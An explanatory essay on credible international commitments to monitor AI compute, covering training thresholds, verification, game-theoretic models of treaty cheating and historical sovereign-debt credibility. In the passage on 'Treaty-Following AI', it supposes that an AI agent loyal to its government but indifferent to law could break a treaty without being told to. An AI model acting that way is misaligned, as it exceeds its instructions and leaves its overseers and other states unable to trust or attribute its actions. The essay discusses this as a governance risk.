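# Credible international commitments on monitoring AI compute

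## What compute monitoring is and why promises about it are hard to trust

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. Compute monitoring means gathering information about how many of these chips a company or country has, where they are, and what they are being used for. Governments and AI developers may want to promise each other limits, for example that nobody will train a model above a certain size for two years. Such a promise is worth little to a party that keeps it if nobody can check whether the others are keeping it too.

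As far as public reports show, no international agreement to monitor compute was in force in early December 2026. Canada was still urging other governments to set up a global AI safety board (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The European Union was still seeking a global AI pact (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Chips, data centres and models

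The behaviour of an AI model comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model does its tasks well. Running the model afterwards, or inference, uses the finished weights to answer a question or write code. One copy of a model needs few chips to run, though a popular product runs many copies at once. Training takes more computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most compute-intensive part of development and puts the number of chips behind an advanced model in the tens of thousands.

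An AI chip does a huge number of simple calculations at once. To train one large model, engineers link thousands of these chips through a fast network so that they work as a single machine, called a cluster. The cluster sits in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. The largest data centres cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars.

Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of a longer paper on verification points out (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international agreement to prevent a catastrophe from AI). If an owner says its chips only serve customers, counting the chips can't show whether that is true.

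AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is much harder to copy. Anyone can duplicate a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. In contrast, only one user at a time can use a given slice of a chip's capacity. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a candidate for monitoring.

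Outsiders can detect a large computing cluster because its power and cooling needs are hard to hide. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images of a building don't show which models are inside. Suppliers can withhold compute, because whoever holds a chip can cut off its user, and most users rent their chips from a cloud company. Compute is also easy to count, since chips are physical objects with a measurable speed.

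The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few firms are involved in making an advanced AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This concentration makes it feasible to track new chips from the factory onwards. It also means that the countries that host these firms can punish a country that cheats by cutting off its supplies, while most other countries cannot.

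### The size of a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. Writers often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed, much like confusing the distance a car has driven with how fast it is going. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), a useful legal survey, describes the EU's limit as a rate per second when it is a total.

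Suppose, in round numbers, that a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice.

- Working speed: 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second
- Time: 30 days = about 2.6 million seconds
- Total: 4 × 10^18 × 2.6 million = about 10^25 FLOP

European law uses that total to set a compute threshold, which is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Above it, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The presumption brings stricter duties for the model's developer but doesn't ban anything. The Commission says the number is meant to capture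 the most advanced models of the day, and it can amend the number as technology changes.

A developer can cheat a threshold on total compute by using a much smaller site for longer. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in 300 days, and 100,000 chips reach it in three. That is one reason to limit a cluster's speed as well as the total. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name thresholds, and their outright bans on training begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of those four also cap speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. The cluster in the example, running at full speed, would exactly reach the lower cap. It would draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

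Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what people worry about. MIRI calls it useful but imperfect. The most capable models tend to have the largest training runs, but some specialised models can be dangerous with far less compute. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model today will miss some later unless somebody keeps lowering it.

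### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring means gathering information about what a party does with its compute. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party has kept a stated rule. Enforcement is what others do to a party they have found in breach. The engineering literature already distinguishes monitoring from verification. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's data traffic, and it presents the device's output as raw evidence for a later compliance check.

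A hypothetical case in which monitoring and verification both work shows why enforcement needs separate treatment. Countries A and B agree that for two years neither will let anyone on its territory train a model above 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring relies on meters in every large data centre, which record power use and network traffic. In the ninth month, the meters at one site in B show 10,000 chips working together for 45 days. To verify what the chips were doing, inspectors go through the operator's logs and re-run a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. They conclude that the site carried out a single training run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

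A now has to respond, but the treaty only requires members to consult. A could stop selling chips to B, but A's chipmakers would lose a large customer, and a third country might sell to B instead. A could also leave the agreement and resume its own large training runs, but that would end the restraint it wanted. Neither step would take away B's model, because B can copy the weights and no penalty can undo the training. A therefore protests, B expresses regret, and both continue as before.

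B could foresee all of this before it switched the chips on. Even perfect detection did not deter it, because being caught had no consequences. Much of the technical literature covers detection but not what should follow it. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, say that their analysis ends at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violation.

The EU's difficulty is more with verifying companies' claims than with penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups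 want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute use.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because, when the time comes to keep it, the promiser will still have an interest in doing so or will have no way to avoid it. B may have been sincere when it signed, but that didn't help A nine months later, when B had the chips, a rival to worry about and no penalty to fear.

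Social scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Agreements on AI compute are prone to this problem because a secret training run might bring a lasting lead, and the other side may learn of it only once the model exists. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers and finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

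A statement of intent tells others what the speaker now plans to do. It can resemble a credible commitment, but the speaker loses little by changing its mind. In December 2026, for example, six companies agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies may well do everything they said. The hiring deadline makes a missed pledge easier to notice, but it does not by itself give the companies more reason to keep the pledge.

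A legal duty is formally stronger than a voluntary promise, but its credibility depends on what happens to those who ignore it. A regulator can fine a company that breaks the EU's rules, but when a state breaks a treaty, other states usually have to decide whether punishing it is worth the trouble. A promise with no legal force can also be credible if breaking it would plainly hurt the promiser. An agreement that every party keeps for that reason, without outside enforcement, is called self-enforcing.

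A party that makes a promise restricts its own conduct, while a party that makes a threat warns another how it will respond to misbehavior. Promises often depend on threats, as B's promise depended on the chance that A would cut off B's chip supply. But threats have their own credibility problem, because carrying one out also hurts the party that made it, which is why A's threat failed.

### Who promises what to whom

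The imagined treaty, like most proposals, involves a promise between states. Each government agrees to stay under a limit and to let the other check that it does.

Firms can also make promises to each other. Two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models) might each offer to hold back the next large training run if the other does the same. But neither has a right to enter the other's data centres, and competition law may hinder agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce. A firm's promise to a state, like the one about auditors, is easier to back up because the government can turn it into law if it chooses to.

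Promises are hardest to trust when a state makes them on behalf of its firms. Bernabei and colleagues point out that industry led 32 of the 35 most significant machine-learning advances of 2022. A government that signs a limit on training is therefore mostly making a promise about how private companies will behave, and those companies have their own investors and reasons to press ahead. The other side has to believe both that the government wants to keep its word and that it can make its companies comply. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

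The inspected party also needs some assurance from inspectors about what they will do with the information they gather. An inspection thorough enough to catch a forbidden training run may also reveal trade secrets or military work, which could weaken the inspected party. This is called the transparency-security trade-off. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them, and how they would keep what they collect secure.

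### From central authority to league

Institutions for handling commitments on compute monitoring range from a central authority to a league. A central authority can inspect, decide that a breach has occurred, and act on it without needing every member's consent. In a league, the members keep the power to decide and to punish, and they act together by agreement. Where a particular arrangement falls between the two depends on the answers to four questions.

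| Question | Towards a central authority | Towards a league |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | The body's own staff, with a standing right of entry | Members inspect each other or share what they find |
| Who declares a breach? | The body, and the accused cannot block it | Each member judges for itself, or all must agree |
| Who punishes? | The body, with powers that members gave it in advance | Members, each free to stay out |
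| Who can leave? | Nobody, or only slowly and at a price | Any member, often at short notice |

Real and proposed institutions seldom give the same kind of answer to all four questions. The European Commission is close to a pure central authority over AI companies, which can escape it only by giving up the European market. The proposal for an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, is more mixed. In the version that Bernabei and colleagues describe, a central international body would track the flow of chips around the world and check that developers use their compute for what they say. Governments would still decide when to intervene, so punishment would work as it does in a league. Such a body could have caught B without changing what happened next.

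The rules for leaving an agreement are easy to overlook. Suppose members may quit on 90 days' notice. A member that already has 10,000 chips could give notice, wait, and cross the EU's threshold 30 days after the limit lapses without breaking any rules. The other members would have about four months' warning.

A supplier club is a league whose members control a scarce input and agree on who may buy it. The concentrated supply chain makes this kind of league worth distinguishing from others. The club can punish a cheat without a right of entry to anyone's data centre, because its members can refuse to sell. Its weakness is again that members can leave. Where a single company makes an essential machine, the departure of that company's home government could be enough to undo the club. A refusal to sell also affects only future deliveries, so the chips a cheat has already installed keep working.

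## Formal models of when a monitored promise holds

In the hypothetical treaty between A and B, B trained a forbidden model because it expected no consequences. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps work out how large the consequences would have had to be to deter B. Most models start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each does best by cheating while the other holds back. Parties that meet only once will both cheat. If they expect to deal with each other again, the fear of losing the arrangement can keep them from cheating.

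### The cheating condition

Time is divided into periods of, say, six months. Each period is worth c to a party if the deal holds and a smaller amount, d, if both sides race openly. A party that cheats in secret gets c + g in each period it cheats. At the end of each of those periods, the monitors catch it with probability p, and if they do, both sides race from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, converts next period's payoffs into today's. At δ = 0.9, a party cares 90% as much about the next period as about this one.

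Keeping the deal forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Racing forever is worth d/(1 − δ). A party that loses the deal therefore loses (c − d)/(1 − δ), counted from the period in which racing starts. A cheat runs that risk with probability p, and the loss begins one period later, which brings in another δ. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ δp(c − d)/(1 − δ)

The same condition applies whether a party plans to cheat once or until someone catches it, because a party that keeps cheating takes the same gamble each period.

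Setting c − d = 1 makes g the number of periods' worth of the deal's benefit that a cheater gains. The table gives the largest g at which the threat of renewed racing still deters cheating.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a 50% chance of detection, a patient party resists a temptation of 4.5, but an impatient one gives in to anything above 0.5. Certain detection raises the impatient party's limit only to 1. With a 10% chance of detection, a patient party resists almost as much temptation as an impatient party does when detection is certain.

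The speed of detection matters as well as its certainty. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, assumes that the victim always notices cheating, but only after a delay. Suppose that a party gets z a year from the deal, takes a year's worth a while it cheats unnoticed, and suffers a cost n for each year without cooperation. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, it keeps the deal when

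r × delay ≤ ln[(a + n)/(a − z)]

With a = 1.5, n = 0.5 and an even split of the benefits (z = 0.5), the right-hand side is about 0.69. A party that discounts at 10% a year will then keep its promise if cheating would be detected within nearly seven years. For a party that discounts at 100% a year, perhaps because it expects AI to overturn everything soon, the limit is about eight months. If that party's share of the benefits is only 0.2, the limit drops to about five months, because it has less to lose.

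The simpler model's six-month period assumed that this delay was six months. If inspectors could catch every cheat within a month, the impatient party's limit would rise from 1 to about 8, because that party would collect only a month's gain before punishment began. This calculation assumes the gain builds up steadily, but a 30-day training run delivers a finished model all at once, and monthly inspections might come just too late.

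### Penalties, false alarms and outright victory

A party caught cheating may lose more than the deal. It might pay a fine, or find that nobody will sell it chips. Call this extra penalty S, and let it fall when racing resumes:

g ≤ δp[(c − d)/(1 − δ) + S]

At δ = p = 0.5 and c − d = 1, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (2 + S). To deter a gain of 1, S must be at least 2, which means the cheat must lose at least two periods' worth of the deal's benefit in addition to the deal itself.

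Racing takes less resolve to carry out than an extra penalty, because once one side races, the other's best reply is to race too. But racing forever hurts both sides, so after a breach they have good reason to resume the deal, and a side that expects this is less deterred from cheating. If racing lasts only three periods before the deal resumes, then at δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5 the largest gain deterred falls from 4.5 to about 1.2. An extra penalty usually hurts whoever imposes it, as A found when it considered cutting off B's chips, so a league has to persuade its members to punish each time, while a central authority that already has the power to punish does not.

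Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose they accuse an honest party with probability f in each period. Detection now deters only to the extent that cheating raises the chance of an accusation, and the deal itself is worth less because it may collapse by accident. Without any extra penalty, the condition becomes

g ≤ δ(p − f)(c − d)/(1 − δ(1 − f))

At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, a 5% false-alarm rate cuts the largest gain from cheating that the deal can deter from 4.5 to about 2.8. Even if nobody ever cheats, the deal lasts only about 20 periods on average.

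Raising S can make up for this, but honest parties will sometimes incur the penalty too. With false alarms at that rate, the S needed to deter the impatient party from taking a gain of 1 rises from 2 to about 2.7. If S is above 40, an honest party would do better to stay out of the deal. The range between these two values is wide here, but it narrows as false alarms become more common or the deal becomes less valuable.

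Cheating is harder to deter when it could bring a decisive lead. Suppose it brings a 10% chance each period of a lead worth 20. That adds 2 to g, which alone is too much to deter the impatient party even with certain detection. The possibility of a decisive lead also makes future payoffs count for less. If the contest has a one-in-three chance each period of ending for good, whoever wins, a discount factor of 0.9 effectively becomes 0.6, and the largest gain deterred at p = 0.5 falls from 4.5 to 0.75. Finally, a party that has won may be able to ignore the penalty.

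Repetition doesn't help sustain an agreement when a successful betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Much disagreement about compute agreements is about how closely they resemble this case. Monitors have to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes if a lead of a few months can be made permanent, but later punishment can still deter cheating if rivals usually catch up.

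### When power is about to shift

The models so far assume that neither party's strength changes while the deal is in force. In the leading models of commitment problems between states, strength can change. Each side still knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, so better intelligence would not solve the problem.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, has two states divide a territory in each period. Either can fight instead, but war destroys a share k of the territory's value. State 1's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ. It would like to buy peace now by giving State 2 almost everything for the time being. But State 2 knows that once State 1 is stronger it will demand whatever its new strength could win, and State 1 has no way to promise otherwise. If both states are very patient, State 2 attacks at once when

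Δ(1 − k) > k

If war would destroy 20% of the value, State 2 attacks when it expects State 1's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no possible shift is large enough to make State 2 attack. More generally, Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what the parties could share minus the sum of what each could secure by fighting.

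According to Fearon's 1995 article, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and may not expect an attack at all. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. Russia's growing army alarmed Germany and Austria, and any Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

Rapid shifts in power are the most dangerous in Powell's model, but *Commitment and conflict*, a later dissertation, derives a broader condition under which relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war. Tingley finds that when a party expects to lose bargaining strength, it has more reason to fight now if it cares more about later periods. Concern for the future can therefore make conflict more likely, which is the opposite of its effect in the cheating condition.

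Compute fits this pattern well because the parties are bargaining over chips, which are also a source of future bargaining power. Powell shows that the same mechanism applies to strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a small concession can bring a large military advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In most cases, the country that is falling behind seems more likely to refuse to sign, or to leave while leaving still helps it, than to start a war. If one side is about to open a cluster ten times the size of its rival's, a promise to use it moderately will not reassure the rival much, but a promise not to switch it on might, if the rival can check that it stays off.

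### Tied hands and hostages

Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength. In the European balance of power, states that won territory were expected to let rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Limiting oneself in this way is a case of hand-tying, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling developed in 1960. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, which makes its threat to stand and fight believable. Similarly, a party can make a promise believable by removing its means of breaking it.

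In the cheating condition, hand-tying reduces g. A country might tie its hands by placing its largest clusters in a third country that could switch them off, or by accepting hardware that makes a forbidden run slower and more expensive. The restraint has to be visible, and it has to be hard to reverse, because a limit that engineers can remove over a weekend barely reduces g.

The economist Oliver Williamson analysed a related device in 1983, which he called giving hostages. In commerce, a hostage is something that one party values and will lose if it breaks the contract. It works like the penalty S, except that the promiser supplies it in advance, so nobody has to organise a punishment afterwards. But the holder may be tempted to invent a breach and keep the hostage, so the best hostages are worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

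Chips would make poor hostages because a rival would want to keep them. Chips that the holder could disable but not use would be better. A neutral body could also hold a deposit and release it only under agreed rules. Members of a league might want such a body even if they kept every other power for themselves.

Promises about conduct after advanced AI arrives involve both shifting power and a need for hand-tying. A leading country might offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that agree not to race it, but those countries may expect it to drop the offer once its lead is wide enough. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that carry out their instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such agents might ease the transparency-security trade-off, since other states would need less intrusive inspection of what each agent did. The proposal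 also responds to a newer danger, that an agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law could break a treaty without being told to, leaving other states unsure whom to blame. However, outsiders would still have to check that the agents in use were the treaty-following kind, that nobody had retrained them and that the state was not running others elsewhere. They would therefore be monitoring software and hardware instead of behaviour, which may be easier or harder. The proposal is best seen as a form of hand-tying whose strength depends on engineering that the paper treats as unfinished.

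### Hard bargaining and shallow treaties

In Fearon's 1998 model, two states bargain over which of two possible deals to adopt before either can cheat on it. Both prefer either deal to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and both are worse off without a deal while they wait.

A long horizon makes either deal easier to enforce, but it also makes each state's preferred deal more valuable to it, because the state would enjoy that deal for longer. Suppose one deal splits the benefits 70–30 and the other 30–70, and non-cooperation costs each side 0.5 a year. The model allows the states to settle at once, but if they do not, the expected delay is 2.5 years when they discount the future at 10% a year and five years when they discount it at 5%.

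For compute, this means that the most durable institution may not be the best one to propose. If a central authority will fix each country's share of the world's chips for decades, every country has a strong reason to fight over its share first. A two-year arrangement gives countries less to fight over, but also less to lose by breaking it. Fearon adds that states will not bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. Most negotiations that historians can study are therefore ones in which enforcement already looked manageable.

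The resulting treaties are also hard to learn from. Governments keep most of the treaties they sign and seldom punish each other for breaking the rest. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require so little. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched to easier music.

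In one model, the depth of a treaty is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Two countries would each set tariffs of 100% without an agreement, and the discount factor is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two periods of punishment, but even a threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping it.

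Some of the historical evidence that Downs and colleagues cite fits their theory well. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. In trade, governments made punishments more automatic as the rules became stricter. The INF and START treaties fit less well, because they required deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what Moscow would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but this answer also lets them discount the cases that fit their theory worst.

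A later exchange concerned a rule in the treaty of the International Monetary Fund. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states complied because they had signed or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still hold them to it when their inclinations change. I think this is the best reply to the shallow-treaty argument, because a promise is most useful when circumstances have changed.

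In practice, a commitment on compute should be judged against what the signatory would have done anyway. If companies agree to report figures they already collect, nearly all will comply, and their record will be little evidence of whether they would keep a promise to stop a valuable training run.

### Races with optional safety agreements

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two AI developers racing for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. The developers belong to a population of 100 and copy strategies that have been doing well.

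Without any agreement, the outcome in the model depends on the risk of disaster. At a speed advantage of 1.5, developers choose safety when the risk is above about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but cutting corners spreads. Below about 33%, cutting corners is better for everyone in the model.

The researchers then let two developers make a binding safety agreement before they race. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that signs and then cuts corners can be slowed down as punishment, either by the other developer, which also slows itself down by doing so, or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to sign is not punished, but it can't expect the other to act safely, because the most successful of the developers willing to sign cut corners when the other side refuses.

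Optional agreements of this kind reduce unsafe behaviour in the middle range. Punishing everyone who cuts corners would also suppress it in the low-risk range, but these agreements do not. The result is the same with both kinds of punisher. However, when punishing badly sets back the partner who does it, some developers sign and then cheat. Han and colleagues conclude that signatories to these voluntary agreements need an effective way to punish each other.

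The model leaves out most of what makes compute hard to monitor. It assumes that cheating is always detected and that inspections reveal no secrets. It also assumes a severe penalty, which in the main examples cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest developer. It is not obvious who could impose such a penalty on a company with its own chips, let alone on a major power. Gan's model of a pause at least includes the cost of monitoring.

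The treatment of risk matters even more, because the model assumes that a disaster wipes out the winner's gains but harms nobody else. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable for society. If an accident could hurt people outside the race, safety would need enforcing at lower levels of risk too, and leaving non-signatories alone would look much less attractive. The results support optional agreements for risks that developers bear themselves, but they don't show that such agreements are enough for risks that fall on everyone.

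### What the algebra leaves open

These models are useful for showing which changes help a promise hold and which can substitute for each other. Faster detection can make up for impatience, and a larger penalty can make up for unreliable monitors, within limits. The models are also useful for identifying claims that don't follow, such as the claim that perfect monitoring guarantees compliance.

The models don't provide values for their parameters. Engineers may be able to estimate the detection probability p for a particular monitoring system, but nobody has measured how much a secret training run would be worth to a government, or how heavily its leaders discount the years after advanced AI arrives. Raising the discount factor δ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the largest gain from cheating that can be deterred nine times as large, so two people can agree on every equation and still disagree about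 whether a treaty would hold.

When the cheating condition is met, cooperation can last if each party expects it from the other, but it isn't guaranteed. Both sides racing from the start is also stable, because neither gains by holding back alone. Real people may be more forgiving or more vengeful than the models assume, which experiments could test.

Most of the models also treat a state as a single decision-maker, and Powell shows that this assumption can matter a great deal. In one version of his model, a ruling faction chooses war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, although a settlement would be better for the state as a whole. A government that promises to restrain its AI companies could face the same problem if the officials who decide whether to keep the promise would gain from breaking it. A penalty that falls on the country might then do very little to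 deter them.

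## How rulers made their promises to lenders credible

An authority strong enough to punish B for its forbidden training run would also be strong enough to break its own promises. It could pass on secrets its inspectors had seen, excuse a favoured member, or tighten the limits on everyone else once they had given up control of their chips. Kings who borrowed money posed the same problem. A lender could sue a merchant over an unpaid debt, but could not rely on the courts against a king, who appointed the judges. Economic historians can study how lenders coped because state loans left written records of amounts, interest rates and missed payments.

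### England before and after 1688

The best-known account, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), begins with the English Crown's habit of changing the terms of its loans. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the principal until 1628. The lenders had made the loan under pressure. When the Crown demanded another loan in 1626, it imprisoned leading refusers or pressed them into service abroad. In 1672 it suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

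North and Weingast argue that needing a good reputation to borrow later did not reliably make kings repay on time, because kings were often at war, and a king who might lose his throne this year cared little about next year's loans. In the cheating condition, war lowers the discount factor δ, which weakens deterrence even though lenders always notice a missed payment.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne and Parliament offered it to William and Mary on new terms. The king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament also gained the right to audit his spending. For each new long-term loan, it set aside a particular tax to pay the interest, and in 1698 it added a reserve fund in case those taxes fell short. The Bank of England, which lenders to the government founded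 in 1694, handled the loan accounts, so a government that stopped paying its old debts would have had trouble drawing on the money from new loans.

A king could still have broken the settlement, but North and Weingast call it self-enforcing for two reasons. The Crown's opponents had removed two kings in forty years, and the settlement laid out what conduct would lead them to remove another. William also benefited from the settlement, because Parliament voted him enough tax revenue to govern and to fight a major war against France.

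The settlement also had to restrain Parliament, since its members were no more principled than the king. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could grant it, while independent courts protected property from both. Neither the Crown nor Parliament had the administrative machinery that earlier kings had used to enforce arbitrary orders, which had not survived the upheavals of 1641.

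North and Weingast combine this narrative with published figures on government debt and the interest rates on selected long-term loans.

| Period | Government debt | Rate on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | None; short-term loans cost 6–30% |
| 1693–95 | £8.4 million | 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1739–40 | £47.4 million | 3% |

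Government debt rose from 2–3% of national income to about 40% in nine years. Heavy borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, but rates fell during this period, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

### Was it the constitution?

*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) compares British borrowing between 1690 and 1790 with borrowing elsewhere in Europe. British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. They also rose and fell with Dutch rates, so some of the fall in the table probably had causes other than the British constitution. Countries that protected property less well borrowed just as cheaply. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

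Interest rates alone may understate the change, because lenders who would once have refused the Crown altogether were now lending it millions in wartime. But these amounts are less impressive compared with Holland's debt, which stayed higher per head than Britain's until about 1780.

Quinn (2001), in *The Glorious Revolution's Effect on English Private Finance*, looked at the loans of one London banker from 1680 to 1705. The extra interest that lenders charged the government for risk seems to have fallen, as North and Weingast would predict. But private borrowers paid higher rates than before, and Quinn suggests that the government's wartime borrowing crowded them out. These findings support the claim that the government's promises to its lenders became more credible, but not North and Weingast's broader claim that the settlement soon made private credit cheaper as well.

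Another objection is that Parliament itself could have voted to default. Landowners held most of the seats, and a land tax helped to service the debt, so defaulting would have let them cut their own taxes. Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that party politics stopped them. Financiers and merchants made up only 10–15% of the House of Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party. Whig landowners voted with them on finance in return for their support on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession.

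The Whigs lost power in 1710 while the constitution stayed the same, which makes it possible to test whether lenders' confidence depended on the party in government. Their Tory rivals formed a ministry in July and then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay higher interest on new long-term loans. In 1711 it made holders of short-term navy debts exchange them for shares in the new South Sea Company. Interest rates came back down once the Whigs controlled both houses in 1715.

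Stasavage also ran a regression on long-term loan rates from 1690 to 1730, controlling for the amount borrowed, inflation, lottery prizes attached to some loans, and the general trend. Full Whig control of Parliament was associated with rates about two percentage points lower than full Tory control. The sample is small, and peace had returned by 1715, which would have lowered rates under either party. The jump in 1710 is harder to attribute to war, since England had already been fighting for eight years. Stasavage's later article, *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), presents further statistical evidence that credibility varied with party control and became secure only in 1715.

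France shows what might have happened without such an alliance. In 1715 several ministers wanted to call the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century. One of them, the duc de Saint-Simon, favoured it because he expected the assembly to default. Most of the Crown's creditors were Paris financiers, while most of the assembly's members would come from the provinces and prefer bankruptcy to new taxes. France set up a national bank in 1716, but the regent who ruled for the young king could close it at any time. The bank printed far too many notes, and Paris prices rose by 70% in about a year, which wiped out much of the real value of the government's debt.

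A compute-monitoring agency's charter may promise independence, but that promise is only as safe as the rules for changing the charter. If the strongest member can rewrite those rules alone, the agency is in the same position as the French bank. Stasavage argues that once creditors have an independent bank, they need to control only one of the bodies that must consent to a change. By the same reasoning, an agency might survive if just one member had both a veto over changes to its charter and a lasting interest in honest monitoring.

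### The king who kept defaulting

Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, faced far weaker limits at home than William III. He ran up debts worth 60% of GDP and stopped paying his bankers four times, but they kept lending to him. *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (Drelichman and Voth, 2011) tries to explain why, using 438 loan contracts collected from the royal archive for 1566–1600, bankers' letters, and the terms on which the king settled his debts.

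The contracts show that the king borrowed mostly from the same bankers before and after he defaulted. Bankers who had lent recently provided 91% of lending in the seven years before the default of 1575 and 89% in the seven years after it. This contradicts one old explanation, that each default ruined one set of bankers and the king then found another.

Drelichman and Voth argue that the king always had to borrow from the same group. A network of 27 mostly Genoese families provided 72% of the money. They lent together, held collateral for one another and collected one another's debts. A banker who made a private deal with the king during a default could expect the others to seize collateral or withhold payments.

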